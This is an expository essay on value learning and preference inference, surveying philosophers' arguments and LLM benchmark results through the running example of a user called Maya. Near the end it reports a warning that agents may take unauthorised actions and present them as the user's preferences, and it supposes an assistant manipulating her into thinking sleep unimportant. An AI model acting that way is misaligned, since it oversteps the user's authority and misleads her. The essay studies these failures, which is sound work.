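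Steiner's central claim is that none of these ways is privileged, meaning that the facts about Maya don't mark one of them as correct. He thinks even the exact state of his own brain would be compatible with different conclusions about what he wants.

In ordinary speech, people already mix several ways of describing their lives. Steiner divides his life into activities lasting an hour or an evening when he says he likes dancing, and into sensations lasting a few seconds when he says he likes the taste of sugar. The two preferences have no common unit until someone supplies one. He finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar, but we could treat that judgement either as a rule for combining the two preferences or as a third preference about how his life goes overall.

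The choice between reasonable descriptions of someone's preferences rarely matters in familiar circumstances, because they lead to the same actions, but it matters more as the stakes grow and the circumstances become stranger. People can picture a whole game of noughts and crosses but not the whole future of a galaxy, so they apply their preferences to the parts they understand, and preferences about different parts can conflict.

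### Goodhart's law without true values

Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a measure tends to make it less accurate as a measure of what it used to track. A 100-question test may be a good guide to how much pupils know until their school starts teaching only the 100 answers.

In value learning, the law usually appears as a comparison between a learned utility function *U* and a person's true one, *V*. Even if the two nearly agree about everyday life, a powerful machine will search for whatever scores highest on *U*, and there the two may differ greatly. This makes value learning look hopeless, because a small error could be disastrous and nobody has a copy of *V* to check *U* against.

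Steiner calls this picture absolute Goodhart and proposes to replace it with relative Goodhart, in which we compare one way of inferring a person's values with other reasonable ways. Somebody could make this comparison, unlike a comparison with *V*. The danger is then that a machine will optimise for one model of Maya until that model diverges from the others.

The two pictures can lead to different actions. Steiner imagines someone with ten models of his own taste in food. Nine give a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the last gives it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten give a familiar curry 8. If exactly one model is true and each is equally likely, the standard procedure is to average the scores, which gives the strange meal 101.8 and the curry 8. The strange meal would still win, with a score of about 12, if the tenth model had only a 1 per cent chance of being true. But if all ten are acceptable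 descriptions of the same person, there is no hidden fact about which one is true. Steiner would then give the pessimistic models more weight, which favours the curry.

The contrast is less sharp than the example suggests. Someone who believes in true values could also distrust a score of 1,000, taking it as a sign that the model had broken down. The calculation assumes that the ten models use the same scale, and Steiner admits that comparing preferences across models is an unsolved problem.

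Steiner concludes from such cases that a machine should avoid pushing the world into conditions where reasonable models of people stop agreeing. He thinks the concept of a human preference no longer applies in those conditions, so there is no paradise there that only one of the models can detect. A reader replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want machines to invent new technologies. Steiner's advice works well against outcomes that a machine has sought out because they produce abnormal scores, but it helps much less with ordinary novelty, which people often want.

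### Preferences about interpretation

If the facts don't settle how to describe Maya, Steiner looks to her meta-preferences, his term for people's preferences about how others interpret them. These include how she wants a machine to model her, which of her wants she endorses, and how she wants the machine to resolve conflicts between them. For example, she might ask her assistant to ignore anything she orders after midnight.

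Preferences about how a machine breaks ties help to explain why some behaviour seems wrong even when no single result does. Steiner imagines a machine that resolves every evenly balanced moral question by picking whichever answer leads to more paperclips. If the options were tied under a person's true values, the machine's choices would not make her worse off by those values, but most people would still object.

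A machine has to infer these preferences too, so it must interpret people before it knows how they want to be interpreted. Critics of idealised preferences complained of a similar circle. Two assistants that start with different rules for interpreting the same person can each find support for their own rule. Suppose one assistant starts by trusting what Maya says. She tells it to go by her words and overlook her lapses, so it keeps trusting her words. A second assistant starts by trusting what she does. It sees her delete every app that holds her to her plans, and concludes that she wants others to judge her by her actions.

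Steiner accepts the circularity. He also accepts that where a machine ends up will depend on where it starts, and says that some such dependence is unavoidable. No neutral rule determines even the starting choice to learn from human beings rather than from the process of evolution that produced them. This dependence gives the designers of the first version a lasting influence over what the machine will count as Maya's values. The questions Steiner leaves open include how little the designers could build in and how a machine should turn Maya's wishes about interpretation into changes in its own workings.

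### Answers that depend on the questions

Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion from the way people answer questions. His essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* begins with a survey of Americans in 1950, who gave these answers about whether journalists should be free to report from the other side's country:

| Order of the questions | In favour of communist journalists in the United States | In favour of American journalists in the Soviet Union |
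|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists first | 36% | 66% |
| American journalists first | 73% | 90% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, reversing the order of the questions would have changed the answer about communist journalists for at least 37 per cent of people. Both groups had heard both questions by the end but still gave different pairs of answers, which counts against the idea that one order brought out people's real opinion by reminding them to be fair.

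Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what these people's real values were. Most of them probably had a mild attachment to both a free press and their country, and the first question made one of the two more prominent. He calls such values underdetermined, by which he means that there is no single answer to find. He expects people's views to change most easily on the subjects they have thought about least. A view that someone picked up by accident can also harden when others attack it, until it becomes part of her identity.

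People's values about the future are even less settled. Hardly anyone now cares whether Richard the Lionheart and Philip of France neglected their feudal duties to each other, and people of their time didn't worry much about the rules for medical lawsuits. Questions will arise that nobody has considered yet, so a machine that makes long-range plans will have to act on values that people haven't formed.

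This creates a dilemma for a machine that tries to maximise what people value. If accidents determine what people will come to value, a capable enough machine can arrange those accidents. If the machine may not rely on any process that accidents can influence, people's values stay unsettled and it has no definite target to maximise. Suppose Maya's assistant is helping her choose between two careers she has never thought about, and it scores well if she approves of its advice. It could ask first about money or about free time, and the order might decide which advice she approves of.

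Armstrong concludes that people will have to choose how to settle their values, and that the choice "is not value-free". He asks whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and replies by asking whether we want it to. People would have to decide whether to count drunken wishes, and they would probably decide while sober. One of his readers mentions a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered sober decisions while drunk and drunken ones while sober, and acted only where the two agreed. Somebody still had to choose that rule, even though it treats both states equally.

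*Constructive Alignment* gathers further evidence that people form preferences as they answer questions and make choices. They look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People often value something more after choosing it.

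That last effect is most common where the original preference was weak or uncertain. So the evidence is good evidence that people lack settled preferences about many things they have barely considered, but it doesn't suggest that Maya's wish to avoid being hit by a lorry depends on how someone phrases the question.

### Hard to find, or not there

One reader objected that Steiner had shown something different from what he claimed, because his five choices make it difficult to find a good model of a person's values but don't rule out that one exists. Surveyors can disagree about the height of a mountain even though it has one. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against the assumption that people have a utility function we can use to judge a machine's work.

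The objection succeeds against the list of choices taken alone. To show that people have no complete set of true preferences, Steiner needs a reason to think that the disagreement would remain even if all the facts were known. Armstrong and Mindermann give such a reason for facts about behaviour. The evidence is weaker for facts about the brain. Armstrong's button-pressing agent shows that someone can read every line of a simple program and still be unable to determine its goals, but nobody has shown the same of a human being.

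The survey evidence supports this view more strongly, because it suggests why some true preferences might not exist. If Maya forms a preference only when someone asks, she had no preference to discover before then. Someone who believes in true preferences could reply that she was always disposed to give a certain answer under ideal questioning. But they would then have to say which questioning is ideal, which raises the same problems as idealised preferences.

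The second objection is that if there is no fact about what Maya wants, then it seems that no machine could be wrong about what she wants, and "alignment" would have no meaning.

This doesn't follow. Some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't, even though there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Steiner similarly describes the target as a fuzzy region of values that we could reasonably attribute to a person, and asks only that a machine land somewhere inside it. An assistant that lets Maya get soaked every week is outside the region on any reasonable interpretation of her preferences. This reply relies on human judgement to decide which interpretations are reasonable. It therefore means giving up the hope that a machine might discover people's real values and be right about them when everyone who had thought carefully disagreed.

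Both objections count mainly against the stronger claim, that people have no real preferences. They don't refute the weaker claim that people have many real preferences which don't form a complete set. The weaker claim also doesn't make value learning any safer. As Steiner's critic pointed out, Goodhart's law was already a problem in the best case, where true values exist and a machine has learned something close to them.

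### Norms for a role

A designer who accepts even the modest claim needs something other than a complete set of preferences to aim at. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI researchers have relied too heavily on four assumptions:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard.
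3. A system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of her preferences.
4. A system aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback, so the sample probably leans towards research that uses preferences.

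Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference is only an ordering, which leaves out the reasons behind it. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against one another as far as she can, and then decides. The second stage produces her preferences, which depend on the context. A machine that has learned only the ordering can't predict how it would change in a new situation.

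They also distinguish several ways preferences change. If Maya stops wanting a job because she has learned what it involves, her later preference is better informed and has a claim to priority. But she may also drift into new tastes, deliberately take up a new way of life, or learn to put up with bad conditions. In those cases neither preference is better informed, so a machine that aims to satisfy her preferences needs some other reason for choosing between them.

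They propose instead to align a system with norms suited to its social role. For a system with one task, these are the standards of that task, and for a general assistant, they are the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one context carry over to another. When options are hard to compare, it informs her choice without pretending to know which is best. It gives her deeper values priority over passing requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

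Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that existing training methods already work roughly like this. The people who compare a language model's answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, rather than which they would personally like to receive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) agrees and adds that these judgements date from when developers collected the data, so the finished model keeps following them while its users and the world change. Changing the target from preferences to norms doesn't solve this, because ideas of good assistance also change.

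Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people whom a system affects to negotiate the norms, and they cite a related proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Gabriel considers instructions, intentions, preferences and interests as possible targets for alignment and finds each inadequate on its own. Literal instructions can produce results that nobody wanted, for example, and people can prefer things that hurt them. He would align AI with principles that people could fairly agree on as free equals. They can support the same principle for different reasons, as a religious believer and an atheist may both support human rights. He doesn't ask designers to find the true moral theory, because reasonable people disagree about morality and even someone who had found the truth would have no reliable way of convincing the others.

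This is a good answer to the worry that a few designers will impose their values on everyone else, but it gives an assistant less guidance on what to do for one person. Gabriel mentions Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. That principle rules out some of the things a machine might do for Maya, but the machine still has to find out what she wishes.

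### Structured values and changing preferences

More recent proposals try to describe the person more fully without returning to a ranking. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) recommends "thick models of value", which record what a value is about, what justifies it and how it relates to other values. A preference ranking looks the same whether it comes from a deep commitment, an addiction or pressure from friends. Written principles are not much better, since an instruction to be helpful doesn't define helpfulness.

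They describe four ways to add the missing structure. Designers can restrict what counts as a value, require a connection to a real practice or situation, test whether a value serves some basic function, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. If honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the listener might replace both, because it explains when each should take priority.

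One existing method is to interview people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. In one case, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A survey of preferences might ask whether ChatGPT should recommend an abortion, which would probably divide people along familiar lines. The interview is instead meant to identify considerations such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. This is a promising way to get past slogans, but people who agree that a reply should be supportive may still disagree about what it should say.

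The restrictions also require judgements. Under one of the definitions that Edelman and colleagues discuss, acquiring wealth doesn't count as a value because it is only a means. That may be right for nearly everyone, but it is a normative assumption, the kind Armstrong said value learning can't do without. In their own comparison of approaches, Edelman and colleagues list thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

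*Constructive Alignment* turns from what people value to how a machine influences it. The proposal divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. It then treats them as part of the world that the machine's behaviour changes:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here *x* is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences, *b* is her beliefs, *a* is the machine's action, and *m* is the way the machine presents information and options. In the formula, these together determine the probabilities of the state of the world, her preferences and her beliefs at the next step.

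Designers then limit the changes that a machine may cause. One limit applies to conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗDₜ ≤ ε

where Dₜ is the amount of disagreement between the layers at time *t*, γ discounts later disagreement, and ε is the most that the designers will tolerate. Suppose an assistant recommends late-night videos, and each night Maya's urge to keep watching conflicts with her wish to be a well-rested person, to a degree of 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the total approaches 2 as the nights go on. The assistant may continue if ε is 3 and must change its behaviour if ε is 1. Observing Maya doesn't tell the designers which value of ε to use.

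The formula also treats a reduction in disagreement the same way whichever layer changes, so the assistant could reduce the disagreement to zero by persuading Maya that sleep is unimportant. A second constraint limits how much she would object to the whole course of events when judging it by her final preferences, but if she had come to love staying up, she wouldn't object. *Constructive Alignment* also calls for protection against manipulation and distorted beliefs, and the proposal depends heavily on that protection. Someone has to decide which influences count as manipulation, because the two formulas don't define it.

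The proposal also assumes that each course of events has a true value for the person, *R\**, which includes both her flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences, and that the machine can only estimate this value. Replacing fixed preferences with changing ones therefore doesn't solve the original inference problem.

### A request for exam answers

Suppose Maya is taking an evening course and asks her assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the ideas without giving the answers would help somewhat with both. Edelman and colleagues use a request like this to show how little an assistant can determine about what to do from an instruction to be helpful.

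The ideal of a good assistant determines more than that. Suppose the course forbids outside help with the answers but allows students to discuss the ideas.

| Possible response | What the role norm implies |
|---|---|
| Supply the answers | Ruled out, because it would be unfair to other students and mislead anyone who relies on the result |
| Pretend not to know the subject | Ruled out, because it would manipulate her |
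| Tell her that the course isn't worth finishing | Ruled out, because the assistant would be claiming to know what is best for her |
| Refuse, and explain why | Permitted |
| Explain the ideas | Permitted |
| Work through a different problem of the same kind | Permitted |

A more specific role might narrow the choice further. A tutor working for the course would probably explain the ideas, because a tutor's job is to teach. But if the course had no rule about outside help, the norm might not even determine whether the assistant could supply the answers. Norms can also conflict, as respect for Maya's independence and concern for her learning might here.

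For a general assistant, the choice among the last three responses depends on Maya. If she took the course out of curiosity, she may want a long explanation. If she already does this work and needs only the certificate, a short worked example may be enough. Her request fits both, so the evidence gap remains even when the assistant's role is specified. The assistant could ask her what matters to her about the course, but if she has never considered it, the way it asks may influence what she decides.

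## Whether language models supply the missing assumptions

Armstrong wanted designers to extract the assumptions people use to interpret one another's behavior and give them to a machine. Developers may have done much of this by accident. A language model learns to predict human writing, and people often write about what others want and the mistakes they make. Novelists explain why a character turned down the job she had worked for, and advice columnists distinguish bad habits from real wishes. A model that absorbed the assumptions behind such writing would treat Maya getting soaked as a sign that she forgot the forecast.

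This would not refute the theorem that behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward function, because taking what people write at face value is itself a normative assumption. But the assumption may be a good one, and if models learned and used it, it would narrow the evidence gap in practice.

### The case for absorption and an argument from counting

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn statistical patterns from what people have written. On his account, people can't dictate most of their values to a programmer because they rely on them without noticing. He argues that the remaining challenge is to make language models apply those values intelligently.

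Smart and colleagues report Arvan's argument that reliable alignment is provably impossible. A language model learns from a finite set of observations, and infinitely many "misaligned" functions fit any such set. Arvan concludes that a model that looks aligned is always far more likely to diverge later than to stay aligned.

The premise is correct. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version of it for learning in general. In their example, an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. We have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Each of the other 16 inputs could give any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. The obvious guess is that the function returns whatever we put in, so that 0 gives 0. But the following function also fits all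 three observations:

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

It turns 0 into 9. Exactly one nineteenth of the functions that fit give each possible answer for 0. Past success with simple functions doesn't determine the answer, because a record of past problems is also finite data and leaves the answer to the next problem just as undetermined.

Arvan's conclusion doesn't follow, because it treats all these functions as equally likely. As with other no-free-lunch results, starting with a suitable bias avoids the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards programs that are *accessible*, meaning short for someone who already has certain information. For example, the words "Text of Hamlet" identify the whole play for a reader who has memorised it or knows where to find a copy.

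This idea suggests how language models could help with Maya. In a bare programming language, the sensible account of her behaviour needs a long description of human forgetfulness. For a system trained on human writing, "she forgot the forecast" may be enough to identify most of that description. The sensible account could then be shorter than the degenerate ones, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture. However, "the opposite of what she wants" is also short, so the reversed account is only slightly longer than the sensible one. Only experiments can show which assumptions a given model uses to interpret the evidence.

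### Moral judgements without labels

One way to find out is to test how well a model judges right and wrong without being given the answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) did this with the base versions of four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and OLMo 2 13B. Developers had trained these versions to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

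The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives the model claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and searches for the best set of true-or-false labels. It scores each set as follows:

score = Σ log P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions

The first term is high when the model would predict each label from the others. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. The researchers can then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

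On 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the method's labels agreed with human ones at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. When simply asked for labels, the smallest Llama base model did little better than chance and the 70-billion-parameter one scored about 75 per cent. The method also beat the chat versions of the same models, even when their prompts included many human-labelled examples, and it matched or beat models fine-tuned on human labels.

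On a second test, ETHICS, the method's gains varied with the kind of judgement. Mistral's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on commonsense morality, but only from 49 to 60 per cent on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two events is more pleasant. In a third test, the models judged statements about whether members of 213 social groups have various human rights. The average error rate was 12.0 per cent for the base models, 9.9 per cent for the chat versions and 4.1 per cent with the method.

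Consistency alone can't explain these results. Reversing every label would turn each "A is better than B" into "B is better than A" without adding contradictions, so a model with no bias towards either set would score both equally. The models must have learned something from human text that favours the usual labels over the reversed ones, which is good evidence that they absorbed some of the assumptions people share.

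The evidence is limited to questions on which people agree. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, in some cases requiring four out of five raters to give the same answer, so accuracy means agreement with a consensus. Alizadeh and colleagues also note that the method seems to work only for concepts that are already prominent in the base model. The method can show that most people consider it rude to quit without notice. A value learner must also determine whether Maya minds being rude to an employer who underpays her, which requires interpreting evidence about her.

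### A value and a surface feature that predict the same choices

Suppose Maya always chooses doctors who explain her treatment options at length, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might infer that she values making her own decisions, or that she likes family doctors. When she needs a specialist, the two inferences lead to different recommendations.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from situations like this. It pairs 11 deep values from two well-known lists, including honesty, justice and respect for tradition, with surface features such as formal or informal language. Crowdworkers first rated which features were shallow and which were neutral enough that neither option seemed better.

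In one case, a user is choosing software to review contracts. In every example, she prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and always works the same way. The test question swaps the surface features, so the tool that avoids harm never adapts and the tool that corrects its errors adapts. If the model predicts that she would choose the first, it has followed the value (avoiding harm) rather than the surface feature (adapting to users). Random guessing would follow the value half the time.

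The benchmark has 400 such combinations of values, features and settings (healthcare and finance, for example). Each prompt gave the model 5, 20 or 40 examples and then one test question. There were ten prompts for each combination and number of examples, or 12,000 per model. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the value, first with the ordinary prompt and then in two smaller follow-up experiments. In one, the model reasoned step by step, and in the other, the prompt told it to generalise the deep value.

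| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 21 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 21 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 30 | 36 |

The models averaged 30 per cent with the ordinary prompt, and all scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The rate also varied by value, reaching 51 per cent for tradition and 42 per cent for universalism, defined here as considering everyone's welfare.

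This is an unusually direct test of underdetermined evidence. The value and the surface feature predict every example equally well, so by Bayes' theorem

odds after the examples = odds before the examples × 1

This is as true after 40 examples as after 5. Consistent with this, the models followed the value 31 per cent of the time with the fewest examples and 30 per cent with 20 or 40. The benchmark therefore measures the assumption a model uses to interpret the examples, and these models mostly treated the surface feature as what mattered.

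The models weren't clearly wrong to predict choices from features rather than values. Someone who has chosen adaptive software 40 times may simply like adaptive software. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that values and features rarely match so perfectly in real life. They also have no human score for comparison, because none of their human experiments asked people to infer a value from past choices. Participants predicted a user's choice correctly in 91 per cent of trials, but only after being told which value the user held.

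The follow-up results are harder to excuse, because telling a model to generalise the deep value removes any doubt about what it should do. That instruction raised the average only to 33 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25 per cent, and the models often focused on surface features in their written reasoning. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so they seem to struggle with working out which value lies behind a set of choices. Humans routinely do this for one another, and value learning depends on it.

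All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages don't describe the latest systems. The experiment also relied only on examples in a prompt, and training the models further on the task might produce a different result.

### Working out one value from another

Even a perfect reading of Maya's past choices would leave out most of what she cares about, because she has never faced most of the situations in which a machine might act for her. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem and argues that it is less serious than it looks because values have a rational structure. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health, which nearly everyone values.

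Many values depend on others in this way. Someone who wants a flu vaccination usually wants it in order to avoid flu. An IRL system that mistakes this means for an end learns nothing about her attitude to flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that a machine should represent why a person values something as well as how much. His formula for the value of an outcome *o*, slightly rearranged, is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

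Here r(o) is the value outcome *o* has for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes *x* that *o* affects. Each term multiplies how much the person cares about *x* by how much she thinks *o* changes the probability of *x*.

We can test the argument on Maya's decision about whether to move closer to a cycle path. Say the upheaval of moving is worth −2 to her. If she cycles because she loves it, an enjoyable ride might be worth 10 more to her than any other journey. She expects the move to raise the chance of an enjoyable ride from 60 to 90 per cent, which adds 10 × 0.3 = 3. The move is then worth 3 − 2 = 1 to her, so the assistant should suggest it. If she cycles to avoid bus fares, the move adds nothing to offset the −2, because she already avoids the fare whenever it is dry and would still take the bus when it rains.

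So the formula extends her values to a decision she has never faced, but it gives opposite answers depending on why she cycles. The scorpion is an easier case because almost any plausible set of basic values gives the same answer. The same is true of many unprecedented disasters, and de Font-Reaulx is right that a machine could predict people's attitudes to them without having seen anyone react to one. Where basic values could differ, the evidence gap remains, and a mistake about one basic value now spreads to everything the machine derives from it.

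The machine also has to infer the probabilities in the formula, which are Maya's own beliefs. Someone may enjoy smoking because he wrongly believes it is harmless, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help him smoke.

He doesn't discuss language models in detail, but his argument gives a reason to think they could help. Human writing contains many explanations of why people want things. A model that had learned from them to reason about means and ends might be able to deal with outcomes that have no precedent, which he doubts statistical methods can do. However, the Deep Value Benchmark suggests that the older models it tested would often have reasoned from the wrong goal.

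### Questions that a ranking leaves open

A model might compensate for weak assumptions by noticing when it is relying on them. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could tell if a person's stated preferences were enough to answer a question. They used GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and asked each type of question 30 times.

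Some questions concerned items missing from an incomplete ranking, and others compared bundles. Suppose Maya ranks four cakes. If one box contains her first and third favourites and another contains her second and fourth, each cake in the first box ranks above its counterpart in the second. But if one box has her first and fourth favourites and the other has her second and third, the ranking doesn't determine which box she would prefer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for lists of 50 items. When a question had no determined answer, a response counted as correct only if it stated this or, in the ranking task, left out the missing items.

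| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two listed items does the person prefer? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Which of two missing items does the person prefer, if known? | 63 | 100 | 70 | 43 |
| Rank four items, two of them missing | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which bundle, when one is better item for item? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Which bundle, when neither is better item for item? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

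The models made no mistakes when the ranking settled the answer. When it didn't, they usually answered anyway. When comparing bundles, they almost always chose the one with the person's favourite item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. This may be a reasonable guess about some people, but nothing in the ranking supports it. The models rarely mentioned that they were assuming anything, and giving them credit when they did raised their scores on these comparisons by at most 17 percentage points.

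Performance also varied with list length, which makes it hard to rely on. GPT-5.2 recognised only 43 per cent of the open comparisons between missing items in lists of 50, but all of them in lists of 100 or 200.

Hosseini and colleagues then made it easier to abstain by offering "not enough information" as one of several choices. They gave models sets of statements such as "A is preferred to B" and tested whether the models could tell if a chain of statements connected two items. Without the extra choice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never recognised that two items were unconnected. With it, all four models were nearly perfect on unconnected pairs, but Claude's accuracy on pairs connected by a long chain fell from 100 to 33 per cent. The extra choice made Claude abstain more often but did not make it much better at telling when it should.

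Letting the models write and run programs removed their errors on long lists. It didn't help with the open bundle comparisons or rankings, where every answer was wrong because the models wrote their assumptions into the programs. Examples in the prompt and instructions to avoid assumptions didn't reliably fix the problem either.

A gap in a ranking may mean that Maya has a preference she hasn't stated, or that she has none. These models filled the gap, which hid both possibilities. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that can't detect the gap won't ask her about it.

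### From predicting judgements to acting on them

A model that can predict what people would say about an action may not act on that prediction. For example, a model that can predict that readers will find a character cruel can use that knowledge to write a cruel character. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a video recommender with full information about its users' preferences still left them worse off, because its only target was completed views. Better predictions help Maya only if something else in the system makes it use them for her benefit.

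Most of the results above concern predictions or verbal answers. Alizadeh and colleagues measured agreement with human judgements, and the Deep Value Benchmark had models predict which option a user would choose. Neither study observed a model carrying out a task for someone.

Hosseini and colleagues come closer in another part of their study, where models had to choose an allocation of goods or a matching of partners for a group of people. A second model identified the standard that the first model's reasoning seemed aimed at meeting, and the researchers checked whether the chosen option met it. Often it didn't, particularly when people's preferences contained ties or were incomplete. The problems were formal and involved many people, and the finding relies on the second model's reading of the reasoning, but it is evidence that a model can name an appropriate standard and then choose an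 option that violates it.

Hosseini and colleagues also warn that an agent with these weaknesses may take actions its user hasn't authorised and present them as her preferences. If Maya asks her assistant to order a box of cakes for her birthday, it may buy the one with her favourite and tell her she prefers that box. She has no reason to question the choice unless she remembers that she never ranked the boxes.

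## Why known preferences can still leave the action open

Even if a machine closes the evidence gap by correctly inferring what Maya prefers, how strongly she prefers it, and which of her habits are mistakes, the action gap may remain for several reasons.

### Ties and incomplete preferences

If two buses would suit Maya equally well, her assistant can pick either, because by her own standards she loses nothing. A small improvement to one bus would break the tie. If it started serving free coffee, which she likes a little, she would prefer it, because the two buses were equally good before.

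Incomplete preferences look like ties, but slightly improving one option may not break them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which costs less, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Maya scores each city out of 10 for cost and for architecture, and has no preference between them. If a cheaper hotel and a newly restored palace then make Lisbon slightly better on both, she may still have no preference.

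| Holiday | Cost | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 |
| Improved Lisbon | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 7 |

The improved Lisbon trip is better than the original on both standards, so Maya can rule out the original. But it isn't better than Barcelona on both, because Barcelona still has the better architecture, and Maya still has no preference between the two. If the original Lisbon trip and Barcelona had been exactly equal, she would now have to prefer the improved Lisbon trip. Philosophers call this the small improvement test. The improved Lisbon trip and Barcelona both remain undominated, and her preferences don't determine which to pick.

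The scores alone don't show that her preferences are incomplete. Wang points out that neither of two options may beat the other on every standard even when the choice is obvious, as it is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. What matters is how Maya weighs the standards. If *w* is the share of the weight that she gives to cost, the improved Lisbon is better when

8.5w + 4.5(1 − w) > 5w + 7(1 − w)

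which is true when *w* is above about 42 per cent. The original Lisbon needed a *w* above 50 per cent. If Maya weighs cost at exactly 50 per cent, the cities began as a tie and the improvement decides it. But if she finds every weight from 40 to 60 per cent equally reasonable, some of those weights still favour Barcelona. Raising Lisbon's original scores by a full point instead of half a point would lower the threshold to 33 per cent and settle the matter, so incomplete preferences don't leave everything open.

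Wang takes this picture from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Such choices can matter far more than the choice of a holiday. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. A small improvement to either option, such as a slightly more useful army post, would not have settled his choice.

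### Chang's account of hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang defines a hard choice as one between options that are *on a par*. We can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects and they are similar in overall value. Cherwell's interview with her, *Ruth Chang* (2026), gives the example of choosing whether to become a commercial lawyer or a philosopher.

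Chang separates parity from three other conditions that can make a choice difficult. Someone who is uncertain about her options is in effect choosing between two black boxes, and may toss a coin. She may also do so if the options can't be compared at all, because reason then can't guide the choice. If the difficulty comes from a vague concept, she may make the concept precise however she likes. But when two options are on a par, Chang thinks that how they compare never makes it permissible to toss a coin. Only an outside consideration, such as a lack of time, could do that.

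On her account, the reasons the world supplies don't settle a hard choice, but a person can create new ones by committing herself to an option. If Maya commits herself to the law, she gains a new reason to prefer it. A machine that tossed a coin for her would take away her chance to do this.

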